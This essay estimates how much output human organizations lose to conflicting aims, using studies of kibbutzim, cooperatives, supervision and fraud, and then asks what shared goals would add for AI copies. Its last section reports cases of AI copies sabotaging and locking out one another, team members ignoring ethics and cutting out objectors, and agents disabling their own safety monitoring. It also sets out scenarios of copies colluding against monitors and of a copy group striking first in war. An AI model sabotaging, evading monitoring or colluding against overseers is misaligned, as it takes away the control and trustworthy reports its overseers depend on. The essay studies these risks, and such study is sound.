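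Craig and Pencavel argue that cooperatives and ordinary mills could coexist for 70 years because a small advantage in production offset the difficulty of raising capital. If cooperatives had been much more productive, they would probably have taken over the industry. Their rarity is therefore some evidence that cooperative ownership does not raise productivity much.

### The kibbutz

A kibbutz is an Israeli community whose members traditionally owned everything in common and received equal shares, whatever work they did. Many of the founders believed in equality, so they had a much stronger shared purpose than most owners of plywood mills. Around 2010, Israel's 268 kibbutzim averaged about 450 members each. Under equal sharing, a member of a kibbutz that size who produced another $100 would keep about 22 cents.

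Abramitzky, in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off*, gives three reasons economists would expect equal sharing in a kibbutz to fail. Skilled people would leave for better pay, less skilled people would want to join, and everyone would be tempted to slack.

Slacking seems to have been the smallest of these problems. Life Itself's *Kibbutz Research* quotes a summary in which Abramitzky credits social ties with limiting it. Size made no difference to when kibbutzim abandoned equal sharing. If slacking had been the cause, large kibbutzim should have abandoned it sooner, because their members keep less of what they add and know one another less well. This is indirect evidence about effort, though, because even in a kibbutz of 100, a member keeps almost none of the money they add.

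Abramitzky found that the most productive kibbutz members were the most likely to leave, but less so where the kibbutz was rich. Members had no private property, so anyone who left gave up a share of the common wealth. As he told Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool". Kibbutzim also put applicants through long trial periods to keep out people who mainly wanted to live off others. *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, which discusses Abramitzky's book, cautions that the data on departures cover only 1983 to 1995.

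Those years included a debt crisis that lowered living standards in many kibbutzim. To keep their best workers, almost all eventually replaced full equality with market wages and a safety net, according to The Forward's *Why the Idea of an Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always a Myth*. A minority kept equal sharing, including Hatzerim, which had grown rich from an irrigation company. Stronger ideology also helped preserve equality, but people born on a kibbutz tended to be less ideological than the founders, who had chosen to live there.

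After pay became unequal, young members became more likely to pursue higher education, apparently because equal pay had weakened their reason to study. That loss would not show up as slacking, since a person can work hard in a job that needs less skill than he could have acquired.

### Profit shares and shared goals

Sharing profits changes how much money a member receives, but not how much he cares about what his colleagues receive. Suppose he values a dollar in a colleague's pocket at *w* dollars in his own. If the firm divides profits equally, he will act as though he kept a fraction

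1/*n* + *w* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

of whatever he adds:

| Value he puts on a colleague's dollar (*w*) | 10 owners | 1,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 cents | 19% | 10.1% |
| A third of a dollar | 40% | 33.4% |
| A dollar | 100% | 100% |

The extra hour, which adds $60 to the firm's profit and costs the member $20, is worth working only if he values the added profit at a third or more of its face value. His profit share alone is far below a third in either firm. But if he values a colleague's dollar at a third of his own, he will work the hour even in the firm with 1,000 owners. In that firm, valuing a colleague's dollar at 10 cents gives him about 100 times as much reason to work as his profit share does.

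This may help explain why kibbutzim could limit slacking and still lose skilled members. A member with *w* = 1/3 will work an hour that costs him $20 and brings the group $60. But he won't give up $20,000 of pay to raise his colleagues' pay by $20,000 in total, because he values their gain at less than $7,000. At *w* = 1 he would not care who got the money, so he would have no selfish reason to leave for higher pay and little reason to argue over wages.

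Estimates for cooperatives and share plans mostly range from no gain in output to a gain of about 14 percent, or an output multiple of 1.0 to 1.14. They compare firms with partly shared interests to ordinary firms that already use supervision and other incentives, and they include any losses from slow decisions and disputes among members. The estimates are reasonable evidence of what profit sharing and joint ownership can achieve, but they don't show the most that identical goals could achieve, because a member who keeps a thousandth of what he adds has almost the same financial reason to slack as an employee who keeps nothing.

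## Why the estimates cannot be added up

Each of these estimates covers one kind of loss, but they cannot be added to find the total because they are percentages of different things. Guard labor makes up 26 percent of the American labor force. Fraud examiners put fraud at 5 percent of revenue. The average farm produces 26 percent less than the best farms would from the same inputs. Microsoft's *Will AI Fix Work* reported in 2023 that the average employee spent 57 percent of their time on meetings, chat and email. Adding these figures gives 114 percent, which would mean that organizations lose more than everything they could produce.

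Using a lower figure for communication doesn't help much. The office workers in Dillon and colleagues' trial spent 16.9 hours a week on email and Teams meetings, or 42 percent of a 40-hour week. With that figure, the four losses add up to 99 percent, which would imply that an organization that eliminated them all would produce about 100 times as much.

### The same hours counted twice

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, 12 of whom are supervisors, and everyone spends a quarter of the week in meetings. Supervisors account for 12 workers' time and meetings for 25, which adds up to 37. But the supervisors spend a quarter of their own time in meetings, so this sum counts three workers' time twice. The correct total is 34. If the supervisors spent half their time in meetings, and meetings still took 25 workers' time in all, the total would be 31.

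Suppose the best firm in the industry also has 100 workers but needs only 17 workers' time for supervision and meetings. It has 83 left for production and the ordinary firm has 66, so the ordinary firm produces about 20 percent less. Adding this 20 percent to the 34 percent of working time that the ordinary firm spends on supervision and meetings would count some of those hours twice.

In Dillon and colleagues' trial of Microsoft's Copilot, regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email and gained about 4 hours of concentration time. These figures cannot be added to give a saving of 7.6 hours, because concentration time is by definition time away from email.

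Bowles and Jayadev avoided double counting within their own figures. For example, they counted someone who supervises prison guards as a supervisor but not also as a guard. Double counting is harder to avoid across studies. Econlib compares guard labor with Douglass North's figure for transaction processing, but the two can't be added because both include supervisors. Guard labor is not simply part of North's figure either, since, as Bowles and Jayadev point out, it is unclear which transactions a soldier's pay would belong to.

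Some studies use the same data. According to a VoxEU column, the study of Italian offices that bought outside the central agency, Consip, used the same purchase records as the earlier study of Consip's customers. An office buys a given laptop either through Consip or elsewhere, so the savings of 28 percent and 22 percent can't both apply to that laptop.

### Shares of different things

Microsoft's 57 percent is the share of active time in its applications that people spend communicating, not a share of the working day. If a nurse spends one hour of an eight-hour shift in those applications and uses them like the average employee, she spends 34 minutes communicating there, or 7 percent of her shift. The figure excludes her conversations with patients and colleagues outside the applications.

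Comparing losses requires expressing them as shares of the same quantity. Suppose the firm with 100 workers has sales of $20 million and buys $12 million of goods and services from other firms, including $1 million of standard supplies. Its own output is then worth $8 million.

| Loss | Share of its original base | Share of the firm's current output |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5% of revenue | 12.5% |
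| Supervisors | 12% of workers | 8% |
| Overpriced supplies | 21% of spending on standard goods | 2.6% |

The conversion reverses their order. Fraud becomes the largest loss because revenue is much bigger than output, and overpriced supplies become the smallest because the firm buys few of them. The figure for supervisors assumes that all 12 move into production, which increases the number of production workers by 14 percent. Output then rises by only about 8 percent, again assuming that each extra 1 percent of labor adds 0.6 percent to output. None of these conversions removes transfers, which make up most of the fraud and the overpayment.

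### Losses that compound

Losses with the same base don't always add up either. If 20 of a firm's 100 workers are guards and another 20 fill in useless forms all day, the firm loses 40 percent of its labor. But if 20 are guards and the other 80 each waste a fifth of their time, the wasted time is a fifth of 80, not of 100. The firm keeps 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, so it loses 36 percent. For two separate losses of this kind, the combined loss share is

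*L* = 1 − (1 − *L*₁) × (1 − *L*₂).

Economists who study farms already combine losses this way. They measure both technical efficiency and allocative efficiency, which is whether a farmer uses inputs in the best proportions given their prices. A farmer who buys too much fertilizer and hires too few workers may be technically efficient but still spend more than necessary. Bravo-Ureta and colleagues explain that overall economic efficiency is the product of technical and allocative efficiency.

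Bravo-Ureta and Pinheiro, in *Efficiency Analysis of Developing Country Agriculture*, reviewed 30 studies and found average scores of 72 percent for technical efficiency and 68 percent for allocative efficiency. Adding the two shortfalls gives a loss of 60 percent, while multiplying the scores gives a loss of 51 percent. The average score for economic efficiency was 43 percent, a loss of 57 percent. That score doesn't match the product of the other two because only a few of the studies measured allocative or economic efficiency, so the averages come from different sets of farms.

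Compounding the four figures that added up to 114 percent gives a loss of 78 percent, or an output multiple of 4.5. Unlike a loss of 114 percent, this is possible, but it is wrong because compounding works only for separate losses with the same base.

### Monitoring instead of shirking

Employers monitor workers to reduce shirking, so a firm with a lot of one tends to have less of the other. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom could produce one unit. Without supervisors, they lose 20 percent of their output to shirking. If ten of them become supervisors, the other 90 lose only 5 percent:

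| | Supervisors | Lost to shirking | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting aims, with supervisors | 10 | 5% | 85.5 |
| Conflicting aims, without supervisors | 0 | 20% | 80 |
| Shared aims, without supervisors | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Highest figure for each loss | 10 | 20% | 72 |

If the supervisors all went back to production, the firm would produce 80 units, because shirking would return. Someone who saw only the firm with supervisors might expect 95. If everyone came to share the same aims, output would rise from 85.5 to 100, a multiple of 1.17. Combining the highest figure for each loss gives a multiple of 1.39, but that describes a firm that pays supervisors who do not reduce shirking.

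Real estimates can create the same problem. Four-fifths of the organizations in ACFE's survey changed their anti-fraud controls after the fraud. If the new controls work, theft falls as spending on prevention rises. Adding an organization's worst year of theft to its later spending on prevention would therefore overstate what fraud costs it in any one year.

Countries also differ in how much they rely on supervision or the fear of unemployment to discipline workers. Bowles and Jayadev found that Sweden had 40 percent less supervisory labor than Norway but 1.5 times the unemployment rate. In countries with output of more than $10,000 per person, supervisors outnumbered the unemployed by 20 percent on average, while poorer countries had half as many supervisors as unemployed. Supervisors in rich countries may also do more training, so fear of unemployment may not explain the whole difference.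 Still, a total that combined American supervision with Spanish unemployment would not describe any actual country.

### Why a sum could be too high or too low

Most of the separate figures overstate lost output. Many include transfers, and others, such as the gains in sharecroppers' harvests, do not subtract the cost of the extra effort and materials.

Researchers also tend to study places where a problem is visible. Suppose one firm in five loses 20 percent of its output to shirking and the others lose 5 percent. The average loss is 8 percent, but a researcher who goes where owners complain about shirking will probably find 20 percent. Adding up different kinds of loss overstates the total further, because the highest figures come from different places and no organization has all these problems at their worst. Losses from sharecropping were measured on poor farms, absence in public schools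 and clinics, and theft by waiters in restaurants.

The choice of statistical method can raise or lower an estimate. *Technical efficiency in farming* (Bravo-Ureta, Solis and colleagues, 2007) compared 167 studies. Average efficiency was lowest in studies that assumed a formula for the frontier and made no allowance for luck, higher in stochastic frontier studies, and highest in studies that assumed no formula and also made no allowance for luck. But in the larger 2017 collection, Bravo-Ureta and colleagues found that averages were quite similar across methods and differed more between regions and types of product.

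A sum would also leave out output that people never produced because they couldn't trust one another. After the American Civil War, merchants in the South lent money to poor farmers who had already planted cotton, which was easy to seize if a farmer didn't repay. Bowles and Jayadev cite historians who found that food crops would have earned the farmers substantially more. A study of shirking or theft would have missed this loss, because the farmers could have worked hard and stolen nothing. Losses are even harder to detect when people never start a firm because they don't trust each other. Nobody knows how large these losses are, so there is no reason to think they cancel out the upward biases.

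### The estimates compared

The last column of the table shows how each figure differs from the net loss from conflicting aims in that kind of organization. The net loss excludes transfers and the cost of any extra effort. "Information" means that people lack facts their colleagues have, and "knowledge" means that they don't know a better method. "Outsiders" include customers, insurers and criminals.

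| Estimate | Base | Benchmark | Main causes | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort on time pay: 17% | Output per worker | Same workers on piece rates | Conflicting aims | Too high: ignores the cost of effort |
| Ugandan half-share tenants: 38% | Value of crop | Tenants keeping 75% | Conflicting aims | Too high: ignores the cost of inputs |
| Finnish chief executives without a majority stake: 3% | Value added per worker | Same executives with a majority stake | Conflicting aims | Too low: leaves out employees' shirking |
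| Guard labor: 26% | Labor force | No enforcement | Conflicting aims, outsiders | Too high: supervisors also teach and coordinate |
| Fraud by employees: 5% | Revenue | No fraud | Conflicting aims | Too high: a guess, and mostly transfers |
| Missing stock in stores: 1–1.6% | Sales | Stock records | Outsiders, conflicting aims | Too high: staff take only part of it |
| Italian public purchasing: 21% | Prices | Office at the 10th percentile | Knowledge, conflicting aims | Too high: mostly transfers |
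| Indonesian village roads: 24% | Reported spending | Engineers' cost estimates | Conflicting aims | Too high: includes transfers |
| Absent health workers: 35% | Working time | Full attendance | Conflicting aims, illness | Unclear: omits idleness at work |
| Farms below the frontier: 26% | Output | Best observed farms | Knowledge, conflicting aims | Unclear: omits losses on the best farms |
| Indian weaving firms: 15% | Output | Similar firms with more advice | Knowledge | Too high: mostly not conflicting aims |
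| Email and Teams meetings: 42% | Working hours | No communication | Information | Too high: much of it is useful |
| American hospital administration: 25% | Hospital costs | No administration | Outsiders, information | Too high: insurers require much of it |
| Excess bureaucracy in the US: 15% | Output | A few admired companies | Conflicting aims, information | Too high: ignores time spent on self-management |
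| Ordinary firms compared with cooperatives: 0–12% | Output | Cooperatives | Conflicting aims | Too low: cooperatives still have free riding |

### Starting from one question

One can start with a specific question and ask what each study implies about the answer, instead of adding the figures. An example is how much higher the value added of a private firm of 200 people would be if they all shared its owners' aims, but knew no more and communicated no faster than they do now. This question specifies the counterfactual, the type of organization and the unit of measurement.

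The only relevant part of the guard labor figures is the firm's own labor spent on discipline, which excludes police, soldiers and the time supervisors spend on training. The piece-rate studies measure the shirking that remained despite whatever supervision the firms already had. Their 17 percent can therefore be compounded with the time those firms' supervisors spent on discipline, but not with the supervisor share of a firm that watches people much more closely. The 17 percent figure also applies only to jobs like those in the studies.

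The Finnish estimate fits this firm well, because the effect was largest in private firms of about this size. It would add at most about 3 percent, and nothing if the majority owner already runs the firm. Theft matters only through the work and resources it wastes, including those spent preventing it. Most meetings would continue, except those people use to lobby for themselves.

The weaving experiment would add little to this answer, because the firms mainly lacked knowledge. If the question also assumed that everyone knew the best methods, the experiment's 15 percent would become one of the most relevant figures. The gap between ordinary firms and the best ones would also be relevant, but it overlaps with the 15 percent because both measure the effect of poor methods.

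Studies of cooperatives provide a rough check on the result because they compare whole firms. If a cooperative saves on supervisors but has more shirking, its output already reflects both effects, so they don't need to be added up.

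## What the figures imply for AI copies with shared goals

If 200 people shared the same goals, they would still be as slow to train and as hard to replace as before. AI copies would avoid those limits as well as sharing goals, and writers who expect a lot from copies don't always separate the benefits of shared goals from the benefits of being software.

### Three forecasts

Shulman uses the word superorganism for a group of copies that will sacrifice themselves for a common aim. The group could save a copy at its most alert, run a fresh duplicate for each short task and delete the duplicate afterward. He thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Frequent deletion would also keep the copies' aims the same, because no copy would last long enough for experience to change them. Such copies could cooperate "even in the absence of overarching legal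 constraints". For instance, a software company needs courts to stop people from pirating its products, but copies with a shared aim would not want to pirate an improvement the group had paid to develop.

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that copies with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly, and that keeping their values matched is expensive. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them. A group that always restarts from one saved copy avoids this problem, but that copy may be worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade can deliver most of the gains more cheaply. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. He grants that copies of one intensely trained worker would coordinate "a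 bit better".

Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive. He expects no principal-agent problem inside such a firm. He also expects "approximately no miscommunication", because copies could exchange their internal states instead of words. But he thinks the conflict with outside shareholders would get worse, because the managers would know everything while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. He is 25 percent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

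Much of the benefit that Shulman and Patel describe comes from copying a good worker, so losses from conflict in human firms don't show how large that benefit is. In Shulman's case, shared goals add to the benefit because a copy that cared about its own survival would try to escape deletion.

### The argument in premises

An estimate of what agreement alone would add rests on three premises:

1. A human organization loses a share *L* of its attainable output because its members' aims conflict.
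2. Copies of one AI have the same aims.
3. Having the same aims removes that loss and causes no new one.

If all three are true, copies would produce 1/(1 − *L*) times as much as a human organization of the same size, skill and speed. If copies disagree about some things, or if agreement brings losses of its own, the gain would be smaller. So 1/(1 − *L*) is an upper limit on the gain from agreement, at least for work that human organizations already do.

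| Loss to conflicting aims (*L*) | Output multiple | Evidence near this value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | Finnish chief executives; British firms' operating expenses |
| 20% | 1.25 | Windshield installers and tree planters on time pay |
| 40% | 1.67 | Ugandan tenants on half shares; absence in public clinics |

The lowest value suits an established private firm whose staff mostly do their jobs, although the Finnish study left out shirking below the top. The middle value suits a firm that pays by the hour for work it could easily count. Compounding the 17 percent from the piece-rate studies with 8 percent for the time supervisors spend on discipline gives 24 percent. The highest value comes from small farms and from clinics where staff could miss work without punishment, so it would be a poor guess for a large company. A well-run firm probably loses between 5 and 20 percent.

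The 17 percent from the piece-rate studies overstates the benefit for people, because extra effort is unpleasant. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that developers could in principle design an AI's rewards so that it doesn't want to shirk. Such a copy would give up only computer time by working harder, so the 17 percent is the better figure for copies.

### Whether copies have the same aims

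Two copies of a model share the same training, but each also gets aims from its instructions. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Only one version could run at a time, and no copy knew at first that the others existed. When their work kept disappearing, the copies assumed sabotage. They wrote scripts to shut down one another's programs, and some locked the others out of the computer.

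The researchers created this conflict by giving incompatible instructions, so it is weak evidence about copies that all have the same job. Large organizations often do the same, though, as when a bank rewards one department for making loans and another for refusing risky ones. The copies also seem to have shared a willingness to settle that rival departments may lack. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), reports that Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce, in which the copies removed their hostile programs, apologized and asked a human to decide.

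A similar problem arises when copies serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes four settings in which several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Naming a leader and clearly stating priorities helped the agents share a budget.

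Even copies on the same team can neglect part of a shared goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave business tasks to single copies of a model and to teams of copies with roles such as research director and cost analyst. On a 0-to-1 scale, consulting teams built from Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than single copies on business goals but 0.48 lower on following the ethical guidelines that Anthropic had trained the model to respect. Copies with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored the ethics of the whole plan. When some copies raised objections, others stopped emailing them.

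The ethics gap in consulting shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. It also nearly vanished in a hospital task, but it didn't shrink in a task about recommending news articles. Better training can therefore bring a team's aims closer to those of a single copy, though not reliably.

Researchers can test a copy's concern for other copies more directly with a game. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds. In each round, each player received ten points and could put any number of them into a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. A selfish player should contribute nothing, while a player that values the other's points as much as its own should contribute all ten.

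Models instructed to put collective welfare first contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round when the researchers told them they were playing against themselves. With reworded instructions, the difference was under half a point and its direction varied. The opponent was actually a different model, and all of these models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current copies. Still, it does not support the idea that a model will treat another's gains as its own just because it is told the other is a copy.

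Copies may also fail to pursue any aim consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same questions at least 30 times and divided its errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Copies on a long project would then make different mistakes. This would reduce their output, but it wouldn't be a conflict, because no copy gains from another's mistake.

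Shulman proposes deleting copies that drift apart and starting again. Suppose a copy needs two hours to read up on a project, and the group resets it after 20 hours. The copy spends a tenth of its time catching up, so a 1.25-fold gain from shared goals falls to 1.25 × 0.9, or about 1.13. Resetting every ten hours would eliminate the gain.

### Losses among copies that agree

Copies that agree can also be wrong together. If nine people each have a 70 percent chance of judging a loan correctly, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right 90 percent of the time. Voting doesn't improve on 70 percent for nine equally accurate copies that always make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh warn that such correlated errors do not average out across an economy. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010 as a precedent, when automated trading probably worsened a stock market fall that wiped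 out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The variance that Hägele and colleagues found offers some protection, because voting reduces random errors.

Similar minds can also struggle to take different roles. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents had to solve a guessing task together. Most groups repeatedly overcorrected, guessing too high and then too low. To stop this, some agents would have had to respond differently from the rest. One model often wrote in its reasoning that the group was oscillating, but the group kept doing it.

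Dividing the work can reduce performance more than conflicting aims do. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same goal and the same total computing budget. The best kind of team did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. The 81 percent gain doesn't contradict the limit of 1/(1 − *L*), because it is measured against one AI, not a human organization.

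In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the size of a team of AI programmers from 1 to 32. Agents each processed the least text in teams of about eight, which the paper takes as the point where coordination costs begin to dominate. But an agent may process little text because it does little work, so the result is a poor guide to the best team size.

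Anthropic's researchers found a task with almost no coordination cost. They gave 45 copies a shared forum and asked them to search 15 software projects for security flaws. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary, reports that these copies found 266 flaws, while copies working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. About half of the 266 were in code that the separate copies hadn't been told to search. Within the same code, the cost per flaw was roughly equal. The two groups found only 12 flaws in common, so their methods complemented each other.

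These losses may shrink. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that most AI teams rely on clever instructions and that developers will increasingly train models for teamwork. Agents already have some useful habits. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), nobody asked the agents to cooperate, but those that saw another agent's entry listed in a shared store read it in 493 of 501 cases. Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, reports in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* that thousands of agents worked for a week on one web browser, though in an earlier post it called coordination among agents "a hard problem".

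### Faster communication and larger numbers

Patel's hope that copies will understand one another perfectly concerns coordination costs, so it needs a separate calculation. Suppose people spend 60 percent of their time on productive work and the rest on coordination, which is close to what Dillon and colleagues' office workers had left after email and Teams meetings. If copies could raise the productive share to 80 percent, output would rise by a factor of 80/60, or 1.33. Multiplying this by the 1.25 from shared aims gives 1.67. This is valid only if the 20 percent lost to conflict does not include any of the time saved on communication.

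| Change | Output multiple |
|---|---|
| Shared aims, if *L* is 20% | 1.25 |
| Productive time rises from 60% to 80% | 1.33 |
| Both | 1.67 |
| Ten times the workers, with the same equipment | 4 |
| Ten times the workers, with ten times the equipment | 10 |

The fourth row applies the rule that 1 percent more labor adds 0.6 percent to output, which may not hold for a tenfold increase in workers. Even so, ten times as many workers would add far more output than perfect agreement and faster communication together. Removing conflict would raise output tenfold only if *L* were 90 percent, and no credible estimate comes near that.

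Adding AI copies helps less when something other than labor is scarce. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam notes that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (units of AI text) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the same relationship held at every scale, ten times as many tokens would bring 1.25 times as many experiments, the same gain as removing a 20 percent loss of output. However, experiments also need computer chips, and the number of experiments doesn't show whether their quality improved.

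When each step depends on the one before, running an agent faster helps more than adding agents. Adding agents made Kim and colleagues' planning teams perform worse, but a single agent running ten times as fast would finish the same plan in a tenth of the time.

### Organizations and conflicts outside the limit

The estimates of *L* come from existing organizations, so they leave out growth that distrust prevents, as it did among the Indian weaving families. An owner with trustworthy copies could open a mill in every town. The country would gain less than the owner, since the new mills would take workers and machines from other mills. If half of an industry's resources moved to mills that produced 17 percent more with them, the industry's output would rise by 8.5 percent.

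Losses may also grow with size, so an estimate from a firm of 200 could be too low for an organization of a million. Hadfield and Koh think human firms can't grow without limit mainly because of human traits, such as slow communication and dislike of work. They cite a model in which falling organizational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialized firms into one of a few giants. Hanson is skeptical because both evolution and human institutions have produced loyalty mainly in small groups. Patel himself expects that a very large firm would still need profits and losses from outside to learn when its plans were wrong.

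As a group grows, secrecy gets harder much faster than production does. Suppose each member of a secret project has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. A group of 100 has a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret for the year, a group of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance, and a group of 10,000 has less than a one in 20,000 chance. Ten thousand AI copies with the same loyalties would mostly make the same choice, so the project might be as safe with all of them as with one. Their similarity could also make the project hopeless, because if one copy would report it to the authorities, the rest probably would too.

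In Shulman's war example, whichever of two powers strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would not strike, but a superorganism might, because it would regard the loss of 90 percent of its copies as no worse than ordinary deletion. To recover, it would have to double its numbers a little over three times. Shulman thinks an economy run by such copies might double in weeks. If each doubling took three weeks, recovery would take about ten weeks.

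Small advantages can also decide a conflict. In a simple model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, each army loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies firing at it. An army of 125 will destroy an equally skilled army of 100 and have 75 soldiers left. A multiple of 1.25, which would raise a factory's output by a quarter, is therefore enough for total victory in this model, though real battles seldom follow it closely.

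Hanson accepts that coordination brings huge gains in war but doubts that it requires shared values. Governments have long used pay, patriotism and conscription to get people to risk their lives. Shulman's example also works only if the copies care about nothing the retaliation would destroy. If they valued the people living near their computers, they would have the same reason to hold back as anyone else.

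Cyberattacks may offer more relevant evidence than nuclear war. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an attack in which AI agents used a message board to share ways of breaking into computers. Other agents then tried these methods, and some of those agents might have failed without this help. The foundation thinks real attacks probably benefit more from coordination than Anthropic's search for flaws did.

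Trustworthy copies could also reduce conflict. Shulman suggests that two hostile countries could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, made up of copies loyal to each side. The countries could regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state, so that neither had to worry about what the other's inspectors had learned.

### Human firms with AI, and people who watch AI

Human organizations will also improve, since they can use AI to summarize meetings, check invoices and detect late work. If this halved the loss from conflict to 10 percent and raised productive time to 70 percent, the copies' combined advantage would fall from 1.67 to 1.27.

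Copies that agree with one another may still disagree with the people they work for. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers cannot be sure what goals an AI has learned, so it is harder to control than its lack of laziness might suggest. By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. That month, ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

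Watching copies could cost a lot compared with running them. Davenport thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and wants governments to ban large swarms (*It's the Agents, Stupid!*, 2026). Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour, and a person earning $60 an hour watches ten of them. The person's pay is then 75 percent of the total cost. If one person could watch 100 copies, the share would still be 23 percent, about as much as a human firm with hourly-paid staff loses to conflict among them.

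A company could save money by having copies monitor other copies. But in Shen and colleagues' software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking it against tests of their own. If all the copies shared an aim that their owner did not, a monitor would have no reason to report the others, whereas in a human firm with dishonest managers, an employee might disagree and tell somebody.
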